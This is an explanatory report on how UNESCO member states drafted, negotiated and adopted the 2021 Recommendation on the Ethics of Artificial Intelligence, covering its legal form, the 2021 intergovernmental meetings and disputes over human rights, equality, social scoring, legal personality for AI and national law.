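# How governments negotiated and adopted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

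## What a UNESCO recommendation is and how the 2021 meetings worked

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding text in which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set out how governments should guide the development and use of AI. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all member states, adopted it on 23 November 2021 (UNESCO, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). It covers AI systems from research and design to use and disposal, and combines general values and principles with policy advice on areas including education, data, gender and the environment. Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first draft in 2020. Governments commented on it in writing, and their delegates negotiated the wording in online meetings in April and June 2021.

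The member states chose the legal form of the text before drafting began, and much of what happened in those meetings follows from that choice.

### Recommendations and conventions

UNESCO sets norms for its members mainly through conventions, which are treaties, and recommendations, which are advice from the General Conference to every member state. Under Article IV.4 of the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a convention needs a two-thirds majority and a recommendation needs a simple majority. Under the rules of procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), a draft convention that wins only a simple majority can be turned into a draft recommendation and brought back for approval.

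The more important difference between a convention and a recommendation is what happens after the vote, not the majority each needs. A convention binds only the states that later ratify, accept or accede to it. A recommendation requires no such step. It is addressed to all members from the day of adoption, including any that voted against it or were absent, but it does not legally oblige them to follow its advice. Governments do not sign it. The President of the General Conference and the Director-General, who heads UNESCO's staff, sign two copies to authenticate them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international AI instruments, is therefore imprecise when it says that 193 countries signed the Recommendation, though it correctly describes the text as not legally binding.

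A recommendation does create two binding duties under UNESCO's Constitution, which every member state has accepted. Each state must submit the text to its "competent authorities", the bodies with power to act on it, within a year of the close of the session. It must also report to UNESCO on the action it has taken. Neither duty requires a change in law, so a government can meet both by passing the text to its parliament and reporting that it did nothing more.

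The duty to report is weaker in practice than on paper. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024) covers the culture field, where all member states must report every four years on three recommendations. Across all the culture instruments, it found too few responses to identify regional or global patterns, and the data were self-reported, often without sources. For AI, Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, said that UNESCO would ask its members "to report regularly on their progress and practices" (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*).

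Governments had reason to argue for weeks over the wording of a text that binds nobody. *UNESCO instruments*, a guide by the advocacy group Right to Education, describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to carry out recommendations. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, expected the AI text to have "significant normative value" as the first authoritative instrument on the subject (*UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, 2021). Campaigners, courts and other international bodies can also quote the agreed wording back at a government for years.

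### From the 2019 mandate to the March 2021 text

Under UNESCO's rules, one session of the General Conference decides whether to regulate a subject and with which kind of instrument. The Conference cannot vote on a text until its next ordinary session, two years later. In November 2019 the 40th session decided that a recommendation on AI ethics was "timely and relevant" and asked the Director-General for a draft by the 41st session in 2021.

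In March 2020 she appointed the 24 experts, balanced by region and officially called the Ad Hoc Expert Group. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) in about six weeks, by mid-May.

A public consultation followed from June to August. The Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, gave the totals on the cover page of the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The online consultation received more than 800 responses, regional meetings had more than 500 participants, and workshops run by partner organisations had about 500. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. Other UN bodies, including the International Labour Organization and the human rights office, sent a joint contribution, UNSCEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*, through the board that coordinates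 the UN system. The experts had from August to early September to consider all of this. The 50,000 comments amount to some 2,000 per expert, so the total is better evidence of how widely UNESCO consulted than of how much any one comment influenced the draft.

Governments then had until 31 December to send written comments on the September 2020 draft. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, did so, along with two observers (participants that may attend and speak but not take part in the decision). The Secretariat worked the comments into the text in January and February 2021 and sent the result to all member states in March with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021). This March 2021 text, which had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, was the starting point for the meetings.

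The calendar was tight because the rules set deadlines by counting back from the opening of the General Conference. The time limits below come from the 1996 edition of the rules, and the 2020 and 2021 dates fit them closely.

| Step | Latest date before the General Conference opens | What happened for the November 2021 session |
|---|---|---|
| First draft reaches member states | 14 months | September 2020 |
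| Member states return comments | 10 months | Deadline of 31 December 2020 |
| Revised draft reaches member states | 7 months | March 2021 |
| Governments' experts meet | 4 months | 26–30 April and 21–25 June 2021 |

Differences between the September 2020 draft and the text that delegates finally approved in June 2021 may come from the Secretariat's two months of revision rather than from the meetings. For example, the experts' list of new ethical issues ended in September 2020 with "weaponization". UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), as approved in June, omits that word from the list and includes "security and policing" and "dual use". Delegates may have made the change in April, or the Secretariat may have made it in February after a government's written comment. The official account of the meetings doesn't mention it. Readers can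 safely attribute a change to the delegates only where that account reports that they argued over the old wording.

### The April session, the consultations and the June session

The body that met in 2021 was what UNESCO calls a special committee of technical and legal experts, a type of Category II intergovernmental meeting. Unlike the 24 experts of the year before, these experts spoke for the governments that nominated them. Around 300 people took part, representing 102 member states, a little over half the membership. There were also 49 observers, including two non-member states, the Holy See and the United States.

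Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meeting. Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was its rapporteur, the officer responsible for the record, and wrote UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the main source for what follows. The chair, the rapporteur and four vice-chairs, from Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh, made up the bureau, which steered the work. Kuwait and the Netherlands helped pay for the April session, and Japan helped pay for the June session.

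The first session, from 26 to 30 April, got through roughly the first 25 of 141 numbered paragraphs, left several of those unresolved, and did not reach the preamble. At about five paragraphs a day, the rest would have taken more than four further weeks of meetings, but the schedule had room for only one.

Al Mulla responded by proposing four criteria for amendments, which all the member states present accepted. An amendment had to be highly important to the country that put it forward, concern the substance of the Recommendation, and preserve the Recommendation's effectiveness as a non-binding instrument. It also had to avoid points of style and phrasing, as well as questions that the meeting had already debated or could deal with elsewhere in the text.

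The second device was a set of intersessional consultations, working sessions between the two formal meetings. UNESCO had announced the April and June meetings in January and added the consultations later. On 17 May the organisers circulated the rest of the draft, with the April amendments that fitted the criteria, and invited more. On 31 May they sent out a compilation that included every amendment received in reply. Delegates then discussed paragraphs 26 to 134 for more than 40 hours, on 12 days over three weeks. They had over 300 amendments to consider, an average of about eight minutes each. Some paragraphs took hours, so many amendments must have been accepted or dropped much faster. Geingos credited the progress to delegates who withdrew proposals that found no support, or did not insist on them.

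Attendance at the working sessions was high, with 130 experts from 70 countries, but the sessions could not make decisions. Only the plenary, the formal meeting of all the delegations, could do that, and any state could ask it to reopen a paragraph.

That plenary met again from 21 to 25 June. It went through the text paragraph by paragraph and approved most of what the consultations had proposed. It also reopened a few points and worked through the preamble and the paragraphs left over from April. On the last day it approved the whole draft, which UNESCO then submitted to the General Conference.

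### Consensus, brackets and recorded concerns

The delegates worked by consensus, which means that a text passes without a vote if no state blocks it, even if some dislike it. Geingos recorded no vote at either session. She wrote several times that the meeting had rejected a proposal "by consensus", in one case just before noting that the state behind the proposal was still unhappy. This could happen because the existing draft was the starting point. Delegations that liked the draft only had to say so, since any delegation that wanted different wording had to persuade the others.

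A state that threatened to block the whole text until it got its way would have had little leverage, because the General Conference needs only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. A lone holdout could have prevented a show of unity in November, but not the text's adoption.

When delegates could not agree on wording, they put it in square brackets, which diplomatic drafters usually use to mark unsettled text, and moved on. After the April meeting, brackets remained in paragraphs 2, 13, 14, 19 and 25. The delegates removed them in June. They deleted a word from paragraph 2 and passed paragraph 14 unchanged. Paragraph 25 also kept its original text because the states withdrew their amendments. Paragraphs 13 and 19 shared a disputed list, which the delegates replaced with one they had since accepted in other paragraphs.

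A state that had lost the argument but did not want to block the text could ask the rapporteur to note its disagreement in the report, and the text went through unchanged. Some delegations called this recorded concern a reservation. That term means something stronger in treaty law, where a state can use a reservation to exclude or modify part of its obligations under a treaty it joins. The Recommendation had no binding obligations to modify, but a government could later cite its recorded concern at home or in another negotiation.

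### How the delegates settled paragraph 2

Paragraph 2 describes what the Recommendation is about. The experts had declined to define AI, arguing that any definition would become outdated, and offered a working description instead. Their first version, from May 2020, referred to "technological systems" that can process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. They kept the phrase "technological systems" in September.

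In April 2021 some delegates questioned whether the text should describe AI systems as "technological" or "socio-technological". The second term includes the people and institutions around the technology. Under that term, a system for screening job applicants would include the program that ranks them, the firm that chose the data and the recruiter who acts on the ranking. The choice could matter for a text on ethics because much of the harm from such systems arises from the practices around them. The experts had already called trustworthiness a "socio-technical concept" in their first version. Geingos did not record which states took which side, or what reasons they gave.

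The paragraph stayed in brackets for two months. In June the delegates agreed to drop the adjective to cover the broadest range of systems. (Geingos gave the deleted word as "technical", but the September 2020 draft has "technological". The Secretariat may have changed the word in the March 2021 text, but she more likely made a slip, since she used "technological" a few lines earlier.) The approved sentence describes AI systems "as systems which have the capacity to process data and information", which is close to a tautology and gave neither side any reason to oppose it.

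Within half a page, the June 2021 text supports both the narrower and the wider conception of AI, so it would be a stretch to call this a win for the wider one. The next lines still describe AI systems as "information-processing technologies", while the lines after that extend the ethical questions to trade, financing and end-users. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024), which draws on states' written positions and recordings of the debates, attributes the overall agreement partly to ambiguity that negotiators worked out in particular debates, and paragraph 2 is a small but fairly clear example of it.

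### What the method gained and cost

After April, the delegates still had most of the text to discuss and five formal days to do it, and they finished on the last day. Without a text in June, UNESCO would have missed its timetable for November, and the next ordinary General Conference after that was two years later.

The procedure mainly disadvantaged states that submitted proposals late. Iran wanted the preamble to refer to the Tunis Agenda, a document from a 2005 UN summit on the information society, but it missed the deadline and the chair would not open the amendment for discussion. In June, Russia proposed new amendments on the ethical impact assessment, a procedure for identifying the benefits and harms of an AI system. Al Mulla held to the rule that the plenary could reopen only amendments already submitted, so Russia could only have its concern recorded. Timing could matter more than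 substance. Iran had also asked early and repeatedly for references to the UN Charter. The other delegates rejected most of these, but the subject was open for negotiation in June, and Iran gained a new paragraph in the preamble.

The third criterion was also not neutral, because requiring amendments to preserve the text's effectiveness favours states that want strong language over states that want softer language. When Russia and Iran asked in June for one paragraph to refer to domestic legislation, opponents cited, among other arguments, an understanding reached in the consultations not to weaken the Recommendation. All the states present in April had accepted the criteria, presumably including Russia and Iran, but they may not have foreseen how the third would work.

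A less visible drawback was that some governments in the formal sessions had not been represented in the consultations. Geingos attributed the speed of the June session partly to the same participants having sat in the consultations, but by her own figures, 102 member states took part in the formal sessions, while the consultations included experts from 70 countries. For about thirty governments, then, most of the text had been negotiated before they saw it. They could reopen any paragraph, but they would have been challenging a compromise that 70 other countries had just reached.

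These judgements rest heavily on the Rapporteur's report, which is an uneven source. An officer of the meeting wrote it, and it is dated the last day of the talks. It names seven member states for positions they took: Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco. Most of these had made a proposal that failed or asked for a concern to be recorded. The others appear only as "some Member States", "a few" or "the majority". A state's absence from the report therefore does not show that it agreed. Some ninety member states did not attend the meetings, and a state that did may have been content, been one of the unnamed few, or lost an argument without asking for a note. For instance, Geingos named only Russia as pressing for wording on the text's voluntary nature, but GPD observed that many states had made the same point during the negotiations.

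*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on Natorski's study of the debates, also describes strong opposition from Russia and Iran, so their prominence is not just an effect of how Geingos kept the record. It includes "other countries" among the opponents, but the Rapporteur's report does not name most of them.

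## Disputes over human rights, ethics and equality

Some delegations worried that a recommendation on the ethics of AI would weaken human rights law. Human rights treaties are binding, and courts and UN committees have spent decades interpreting them. Ethical values are not binding and have no comparable bodies to interpret them, so a government might cite a separate ethical standard to excuse conduct that its treaties forbid. In UNESCO's report of the meetings, Geingos described the fear that people would come to see human rights as "not fit for purpose" and let ethics replace them.

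### Ethics and human rights law

The experts' September 2020 draft for UNESCO gave these delegations reason to worry. According to its preamble, ethical values "can powerfully shape" policy measures and legal norms by giving guidance where the reach of existing norms is unclear or where no norms exist yet. On this view, ethics guides new areas before laws cover them.

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who chaired the expert group's bureau, defended the idea in an interview with the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut, *'Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept'*. She said that values should guide how legal norms are shaped but are not legal norms themselves, and that ethics is "much more dynamic than international law". She also said that all legislation should comply with human rights.

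The worried delegations wanted the preamble to say that ethical principles supplement existing law and neither replace nor shape it. Many others correctly objected that this would completely change the paragraph's meaning. The chair of the experts' bureau assured the meeting that nobody intended to replace the law, but delegates still insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source. UNESCO's June 2021 text says that ethical values "can help develop and implement" rights-based policy and legal norms, and it omits the earlier phrase about unclear or missing norms. That deletion probably matters more than the change to a weaker verb, because the old phrase had allowed ethics to operate without law in some areas.

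Other changes between the two drafts also gave more weight to law. The experts' list of foundations for AI norms began with ethics, while the June list begins with international and national legal frameworks. A new passage in paragraph 11 requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A few delegations wanted the preamble to put ethical standards "on the basis of" international law. They got "in full respect of" instead, which means the standards must not conflict with international law but doesn't make that law their source.

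However, the delegates did not make this change throughout the text. Paragraph 10 still gives values "a powerful role" in shaping legal norms, as it did in September 2020. This may be because the delegates approved that paragraph at the April session, two months before they reached the preamble.

GPD had argued against the ethical approach in April 2021, when it assessed the March text. It said that human rights law already covers most of the harms, such as discrimination and intrusions on privacy, and that UN principles on business and human rights set out what companies must do. In its view, an alternative framework would imply that this law was inadequate and invite weaker standards. GPD accepted that some people turn to ethics in good faith, but thought others wanted to avoid their obligations. It also complained that the draft listed around 100 policy recommendations in no order of priority,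 with advice on human oversight alongside advice on museums and digital training for artists.

By August, GPD was partly satisfied. It found the final text more clearly grounded in human rights law, with ethics "for the most part" supplementing that law rather than replacing it. GPD's position had also shifted slightly, since in April it had wanted the text to build on human rights law rather than supplement it. It still objected to undefined terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies, and feared that ethical impact assessments would distract from assessments based purely on human rights.

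### What may be called a right

Some delegations wanted to reserve the word "right" for those in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If being told about an automated decision is a right, a person can demand it, and a government that refuses has violated that right rather than merely ignored advice about good practice. Geingos recorded substantial discussion of the issue in the intersessional consultations. The delegates agreed to keep the word for privacy but drop it for access to information and for being informed about algorithmic processing.

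The word disappeared from other passages too, though she did not record a debate on each of them.

| Subject | September 2020 draft | June 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A right, under the heading "Privacy" | A right, under the heading "Right to Privacy, and Data Protection" |
| Decisions based on algorithms | People have "the right to be aware" of them | People "should be fully informed" of them |
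| AI systems that imitate living beings | States protect users' right to identify them | States ensure that users can identify them, refuse the interaction and request human intervention |
| Personal data in AI systems | A right to access and a right to erasure | An "ability to access and erase", with exceptions |

Delegates removed the "right to be aware" during the negotiations. *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告案の現状* (2021), by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), reproduces the paragraph as it stood before the negotiations, with the phrase still included.

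UNESCO's September 2020 draft had only a general provision for requesting explanations. The June 2021 text added a paragraph covering decisions informed by an algorithm as well as those based on one. If a bank officer refuses a loan after looking at a computer-generated score, the applicant should be told about the score. People should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. Campaigners can no longer cite the Recommendation as recognising a new right, but since it is not binding, people seem to have gained more from the change than they lost.

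The United Kingdom and Singapore asked Geingos to record that they would have preferred the Universal Declaration's wording on privacy, which protects people from "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence". She did not give their reasons. The Declaration's wording is narrower than the approved sentence, under which everyone must respect, protect and promote privacy throughout an AI system's life. It leaves more room for intrusions that a government can justify.

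States also disagreed about who should receive information. Iran wanted governments, as well as people, to be told when a decision is based on an algorithm, because governments are responsible for national security and stability. According to the Japanese ministry, Japan proposed adding intellectual property to the interests that can limit transparency, so that nobody could use the transparency principle to press companies for trade secrets, but it could not get consensus. Singapore had a similar concern about a sentence under which serious threats to human rights may require the sharing of code or datasets, because the sentence did not specify who would receive them. The delegates kept the sentence and recorded Singapore's concern.

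### Discrimination, gender and language

In UNESCO's September 2020 draft, the experts included sexual orientation and gender identity in the list of grounds on which nobody should face discrimination. The list appeared three times, in the paragraphs on dignity, diversity and fairness. UNESCO's June 2021 text has a different list in the same places. It omits both grounds, as well as sex, indigenous origin and property, but keeps gender. It adds race, colour, descent and "economic or social condition of birth".

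Both lists are open-ended. The first ends with "other status" and the second with "any other grounds", so a government that wants to protect gay or transgender people can interpret the June text as covering them. But the text does not oblige governments that leave them out to explain why.

A working group wrote the new list in April. The plenary did not approve it, but the delegates returned to it in the consultations and used it in June to settle the two bracketed paragraphs. Geingos did not mention sexual orientation or gender identity, and she did not say that any state had asked for their removal. The working group may have removed them, or the Secretariat may already have done so in its revision of early 2021. The record doesn't show which, or at whose request.

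Related wording also changed elsewhere in the text. The experts had called for preventing violence against girls and women "and all other types of gender identities", but the June text refers instead to "under-represented groups". The experts had also included trade union membership and sexual life among their examples of sensitive personal data. The June text omits both, and its examples follow the new list of grounds.

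The Recommendation kept the term "gender diversity" over Russia's objection. In June, Russia reopened paragraph 92 and proposed replacing the term with "gender equality" or adding "boys and men". The other delegations strongly preferred to keep the paragraph, so Russia put on record its concern that not all countries recognise gender diversity as a concept. The dispute was more about the term than the paragraph's measures, which are incentives for girls and women to enter AI research and action against stereotyping and harassment. The paragraph's wording had not changed since the experts wrote it in 2020.

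Some delegates, including Russia's, wanted paragraph 106 to mention minority languages. The paragraph calls for teaching materials on AI ethics in local languages, "including indigenous languages", and the meeting decided that "local" already covered minority languages. Russia asked the rapporteur to note that the omission might exclude linguistic minorities. It had a point, since "local" would also have covered indigenous languages, which the paragraph names. The South China Morning Post article *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* later quoted one of UNESCO's aims, that the dominance of English should not come "at the expense of minority languages".

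In paragraph 65, the experts asked states in September 2020 to ensure that those who develop and use AI act consistently with human rights law, while showing "awareness and respect" for cultural diversity, including local customs and religious traditions. They did not say which should prevail if human rights and local custom conflicted. By June 2021 the paragraph put human rights first, with the added words "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

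Iran and Russia tried to delete the clause giving human rights precedence. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and religious traditions, so it was not simply defending tradition against rights. Iran's proposal would have kept that reference while removing the priority of human rights. The other delegations considered the paragraph a delicate compromise and kept both phrases. Geingos called the version they kept the "original text", which suggests that the Secretariat had added the clause on precedence before the meetings began.

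### How paragraph 26 changed

Paragraph 26 contains the Recommendation's best-known sentence, which opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. The paragraph does not define either term. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them according to the score.

Apart from its last sentence, the September 2020 version of the paragraph was only about choosing an AI method, which should be proportional to a legitimate aim, respect the values in the text, suit the context and rest on sound science. The last sentence reserved the final decision for humans in "life and death decisions". In April 2021, GPD quoted the same sentence from the March text and criticised it. GPD wanted a human to make the final decision wherever an AI system could seriously affect someone's rights, such as in criminal sentencing.

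UNESCO's June 2021 text is considerably stronger. The tests now apply to the choice to use AI at all, and the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights". A human must have the final say over decisions that may involve life and death or whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse". The paragraph also has a new final sentence, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

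The broader requirement for human decisions must have been added during the consultations or the June session, since it was not in the March text and the April session did not get past paragraph 25. The new last sentence was probably added then too, since GPD did not mention it in April but welcomed it as additional language in August. "In particular" also fits awkwardly after a sentence about human decisions, which suggests that the prohibition was added after the rest of the paragraph was finished.

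It is unknown who proposed either change, and Geingos described no debate on the paragraph. On 21 April 2021, five days before the first session, the European Commission proposed banning some social scoring by public authorities, so the idea was already in circulation.

There is also no evidence of what China said about the sentence. The South China Morning Post contrasted it with China's surveillance system but did not report China's position in the talks. UNESCO's spokeswoman Gabriela Ramos told the paper that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights, but she did not name any country. China was among the states that raised technical amendments at the General Conference in November, according to the Japanese ministry's *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), but the text passed without substantive change. IPS noted in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) that UNESCO's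 members at the time included states known to carry out such surveillance.

The newspaper called the sentence a ban, which is too strong for "should not" in a voluntary text. A government can also deny that its system is for "mass surveillance purposes" and describe it as crime prevention.

By June, paragraph 36 had a new sentence: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." GPD considered this an improvement but still too weak, because it wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. That criticism is a little harsh, because it leaves out the change to paragraph 26. A prison sentence is hard to reverse, so paragraph 26 now arguably covers GPD's example from April. It still doesn't cover the many decisions with legal effects that are easy to reverse, such as parking fines.

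### Legal personality for AI systems

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have it, so they can own property and be sued. Paragraph 68 of both drafts advises states that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves" and that responsibility must always lie with people or existing legal entities.

Japan asked the other delegations to delete the advice against giving AI systems legal personality. The Japanese ministry argued that the law might one day need legal personality for AI to divide up liability, and that there was no international consensus against it. For example, if a delivery robot injured someone and nobody was at fault, a limited form of legal personality could let the robot hold its own insurance or assets to pay the victim. One objection is that the manufacturer could avoid paying by leaving the robot liable, even if it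 owned almost nothing.

Japan tried to remove the clause against legal personality for AI. Its delegates said they sympathised with the fear that legal personality would undermine a human-centred society, but argued that partial personality might help to build such a society more flexibly. The other delegations kept the clause to uphold human oversight, by what Geingos called a strong consensus. Her report records Japan's comment that it was important not to close the door on the discussion, but omits its attempt to remove the clause. Other concerns in the report may also be milder than the proposals behind them.

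### From harmony to justice

The experts had wanted the text to include ideas from outside Europe and North America. One of their four values was "Living in harmony and peace". Ruttkamp-Bloem told Rathenau Instituut that this value combined Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interconnectedness, with Latin American and Asian ideas about living in harmony with nature. She summarised Ubuntu as "I am because we are", and said it follows that denying another person's dignity means denying one's own.

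By June 2021 the value's title had become "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and the word "harmony" no longer appeared in any of its three paragraphs. In the experts' draft, each person is part of a larger whole, and harm to others makes that whole smaller. In the later text, the whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". The later text also replaced a search for "consensus with others" with "care for others", and added references to human rights and to "freedom and autonomous decision-making". Each change gives the individual a little more protection against the group. The new title probably came from the Secretariat, because GPD had already complained that "just" societies were undefined when it assessed the March text.

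During discussion of paragraph 23, the United Kingdom asked what its content was based on. Geingos recorded the answer as Ubuntu, with references to three writers on African philosophy, and did not mention the Latin American and Asian ideas. She described the British question as a request for clarification, so there is no basis for calling it an objection.

The extent of Ubuntu's influence on the rest of the text is doubtful. Dorine van Norren, who coordinated UNESCO affairs for the Dutch government until 2020, wrote in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020), before the intergovernmental talks, that nobody knew how far South Africa had raised Ubuntu at UNESCO. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022), she argued that the expert input to UNESCO's work centred largely on Western principles presented as universal.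 She welcomed the wide consultation but cautioned that it does not automatically reach African philosophers, since many of those consulted have had a Western education.

Fuller use of Ubuntu might have changed the Recommendation's treatment of privacy. She describes Ubuntu as favouring openness towards other members of one's group over individual privacy, but calling for stronger protection of the group's own privacy. The experts had partly provided for this in UNESCO's September 2020 draft, which called for privacy to be protected "both at the personal and collective level". That phrase is missing from the June 2021 text, where the closest equivalent is a new clause in paragraph 47 on respect for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data.

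## Disputes over national law, voluntary application and development

Several governments also wanted the Recommendation to leave them free to follow their own laws. In UNESCO's report of the meetings, Geingos named Russia and Iran most often among those asking for such safeguards. Other delegations often replied that a non-binding text did not need them. But they did not apply that reasoning consistently, and the June 2021 text contains quite a few safeguards.

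### Voluntary application and constitutional practice

Russia had its clearest success in the sentence that asks member states to apply the Recommendation, which comes just before the numbered paragraphs. It proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to emphasize that the document was non-binding. Several delegations thought this was already obvious, but nobody blocked the addition.

The addition changes less than it seems to, because it covers only how states apply the provisions. Under UNESCO's Constitution, states must still submit the text to national authorities and report on it. The sentence also retains the request for "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". The addition's value to Russia was mainly political, because a government that ignores the Recommendation can now cite this wording in its defence.

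Some delegations also objected to the word "constitutions" in the same sentence because other UNESCO documents do not use it and some countries have no formal written constitution. The meeting chose "constitutional practice", the term in UNESCO's rules on recommendations. Poland and Morocco asked Geingos to record their concern that the two differ, that international law should comply with constitutions rather than constitutional practice, and that the text could have kept both. A constitution is a document that a court can enforce against a government, while practice includes the habits of parliaments, ministers and judges. The choice could matter to a state whose constitution ranks above its treaties.

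In UNESCO's September 2020 draft, the sentence used "constitutional practice" twice and did not mention "constitutions", so the disputed word must have come from the Secretariat's revision or a delegation's amendment. The draft sentence ended with a call for conformity with "international law, as well as constitutional practice". The June 2021 version ends with international law, "including international human rights law", and mentions constitutional practice only once, earlier in the sentence. Poland and Morocco recorded no concern about that change, which seems at least as important as the one they disliked.

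### Open data and whistle-blowers

In June, Russia and Iran asked to add a reference to domestic legislation to paragraph 75, which advises states to promote open data (data that anyone can reuse). The paragraph suggests, for example, open repositories for data and source code that the state holds or has paid for. A large majority refused, arguing that the Recommendation was non-binding, that it was understood to respect each country's legislation, and that delegates had agreed in the consultations not to weaken it. Russia had its concern recorded.

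The argument that a non-binding text needs no safeguards is inconsistent with the delegates' decisions to accept "on a voluntary basis" and to mention domestic law in other paragraphs. Paragraph 30, on unequal access to technology and data, is particularly hard for the majority to explain. By June it included the words "in accordance with relevant national, regional and international legal frameworks", which the experts had not written. A lawyer comparing the two paragraphs could reasonably ask whether the omission from paragraph 75 was deliberate.

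The majority's wish not to weaken the text also suggests that they expected it to influence governments, as GPD did.

A better argument against the amendment, which Geingos did not record anyone making, was that it could let governments avoid reform. Under paragraph 75, states should consider "reviewing their policies and regulatory frameworks". If that advice applied only as far as existing law allowed, a government with a strict secrecy law could follow it without changing anything. Russia and Iran probably lost little, because the paragraph already covers only the "safe, fair, legal and ethical" sharing of data. By June, paragraph 141 also had a general safeguard, absent from the September 2020 draft, under which nothing in the Recommendation prejudices "States' obligations or rights under international law".

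Their objection to protecting whistle-blowers, people who report wrongdoing inside an organisation, was weaker. The experts had asked in paragraph 43 for oversight, impact assessment and due diligence, and the June text added "whistle-blowers protection". An engineer who warns a regulator that her employer's system discriminates against some patients might need this protection to keep her job. Most delegations wanted to keep the phrase because some countries could treat whistle-blowers as a threat. Russia and Iran asked Geingos to note that their legislation made no such distinction, so the provision would be meaningless there. But under the paragraph these protections "should be developed", so a country that lacks such a law has a reason to develop one.

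### UNESCO's role in assessment and monitoring

Russia also wanted to limit what UNESCO itself would do after adoption. The draft gave UNESCO two main tools to develop: a method for ethical impact assessments and a readiness assessment. The readiness assessment helps a government find out how well its laws, skills and infrastructure equip it to carry out the Recommendation.

Russia wanted both tools to be available "upon request". It also thought the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job, and that such a long section was premature for a new subject. It wanted "Ethical Impact Assessment" in lower case in paragraph 49. The capitals suggest a particular UNESCO product, while the lower-case term could cover any similar procedure, including one a government designs for itself.

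Because these proposals were new, the chair did not open them for negotiation, but other delegations responded to them. They said that UNESCO regularly sets standards, trains officials and develops methods. They also pointed out that the consultations had added "interested Member States" to paragraph 49, which made clear that UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted its help. UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for social and human sciences said that practical tools were part of the organization's mandate and that it had done similar work for earlier instruments.

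The word "interested" gave Russia most of what it wanted from "upon request", because neither wording requires a government to undergo an assessment. The main difference is that UNESCO can approach a government it thinks might be interested, whereas "upon request" would have required UNESCO to wait for the government to ask.

The comparison with the September 2020 draft also suggests that Russia's complaint came a little late. The experts had wanted UNESCO to publish "a comparative index" of policies on AI ethics and to develop "globally accepted" methods of assessment. UNESCO staff could have compiled the index from published laws and statistics, so it could have ranked countries that never asked for UNESCO's help. By June 2021, the index had been removed and the methods were described as "UNESCO" methods instead of "globally accepted" ones. Member states would monitor and evaluate their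 own policies, while UNESCO could contribute methods, analysis and reporting. Even so, GPD considered the task of developing an ethical impact assessment one of the Recommendation's most significant outcomes.

India is one of the countries that have since used the readiness assessment. It launched its report with UNESCO in New Delhi in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

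### Legal norms, data and solidarity

Other changes between the two drafts also affected how much freedom states kept.

| Subject | September 2020 draft | June 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of global ethical standards | "harmonizing AI-related legal norms" | "developing AI-related norms" |
| International law on AI | States should develop "an international legal framework" to encourage cooperation | No equivalent |
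| Data within a state's territory | "Data sovereignty" means that states regulate it | States "can regulate" it; the term "data sovereignty" is gone |
| Governance of personal data | "respects data sovereignty" | "keeps individuals in control of their personal data" |
| Richer countries' duty to share AI's benefits | "an obligation of solidarity" | "a responsibility of solidarity" |
| Equity between town and country | Governments "are obliged to demonstrate" it | States "should promote" it |

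Geingos described a debate only about "harmonising". Some delegations argued that nobody had an international mandate to harmonise legal norms on AI, and that a variety of norms might help countries to improve them. If one country requires companies to register risky systems and another relies on lawsuits, for instance, others can see which works better. The delegates settled on "developing", but Russia recorded a reservation about that too, because it thought such language premature before the adoption of international ethical standards. This objection is hard to follow, because the sentence was in the preamble of the document that would set those standards.

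The removal of the proposed legal framework may matter more than the change of verb. The framework was the closest the experts came to asking for a treaty, and Geingos gave no reason for removing it.

The June text drops the term "data sovereignty", which governments often use to justify keeping data on servers in their own country, but leaves states most of the power behind it. They can still regulate data "generated within or passing through their territories". In the preceding sentence, on respect for sovereignty, "must" replaces "should". The passage on personal data, however, now gives control to the individual instead of the state.

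Iran also wanted to protect the state's role in data governance. By June, paragraph 33 called for a "multi-stakeholder approach" to data protection, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments. Iran accepted this, but asked Geingos to record that it understood the term as used in the Tunis Agenda, which reserves policy authority over the internet to states.

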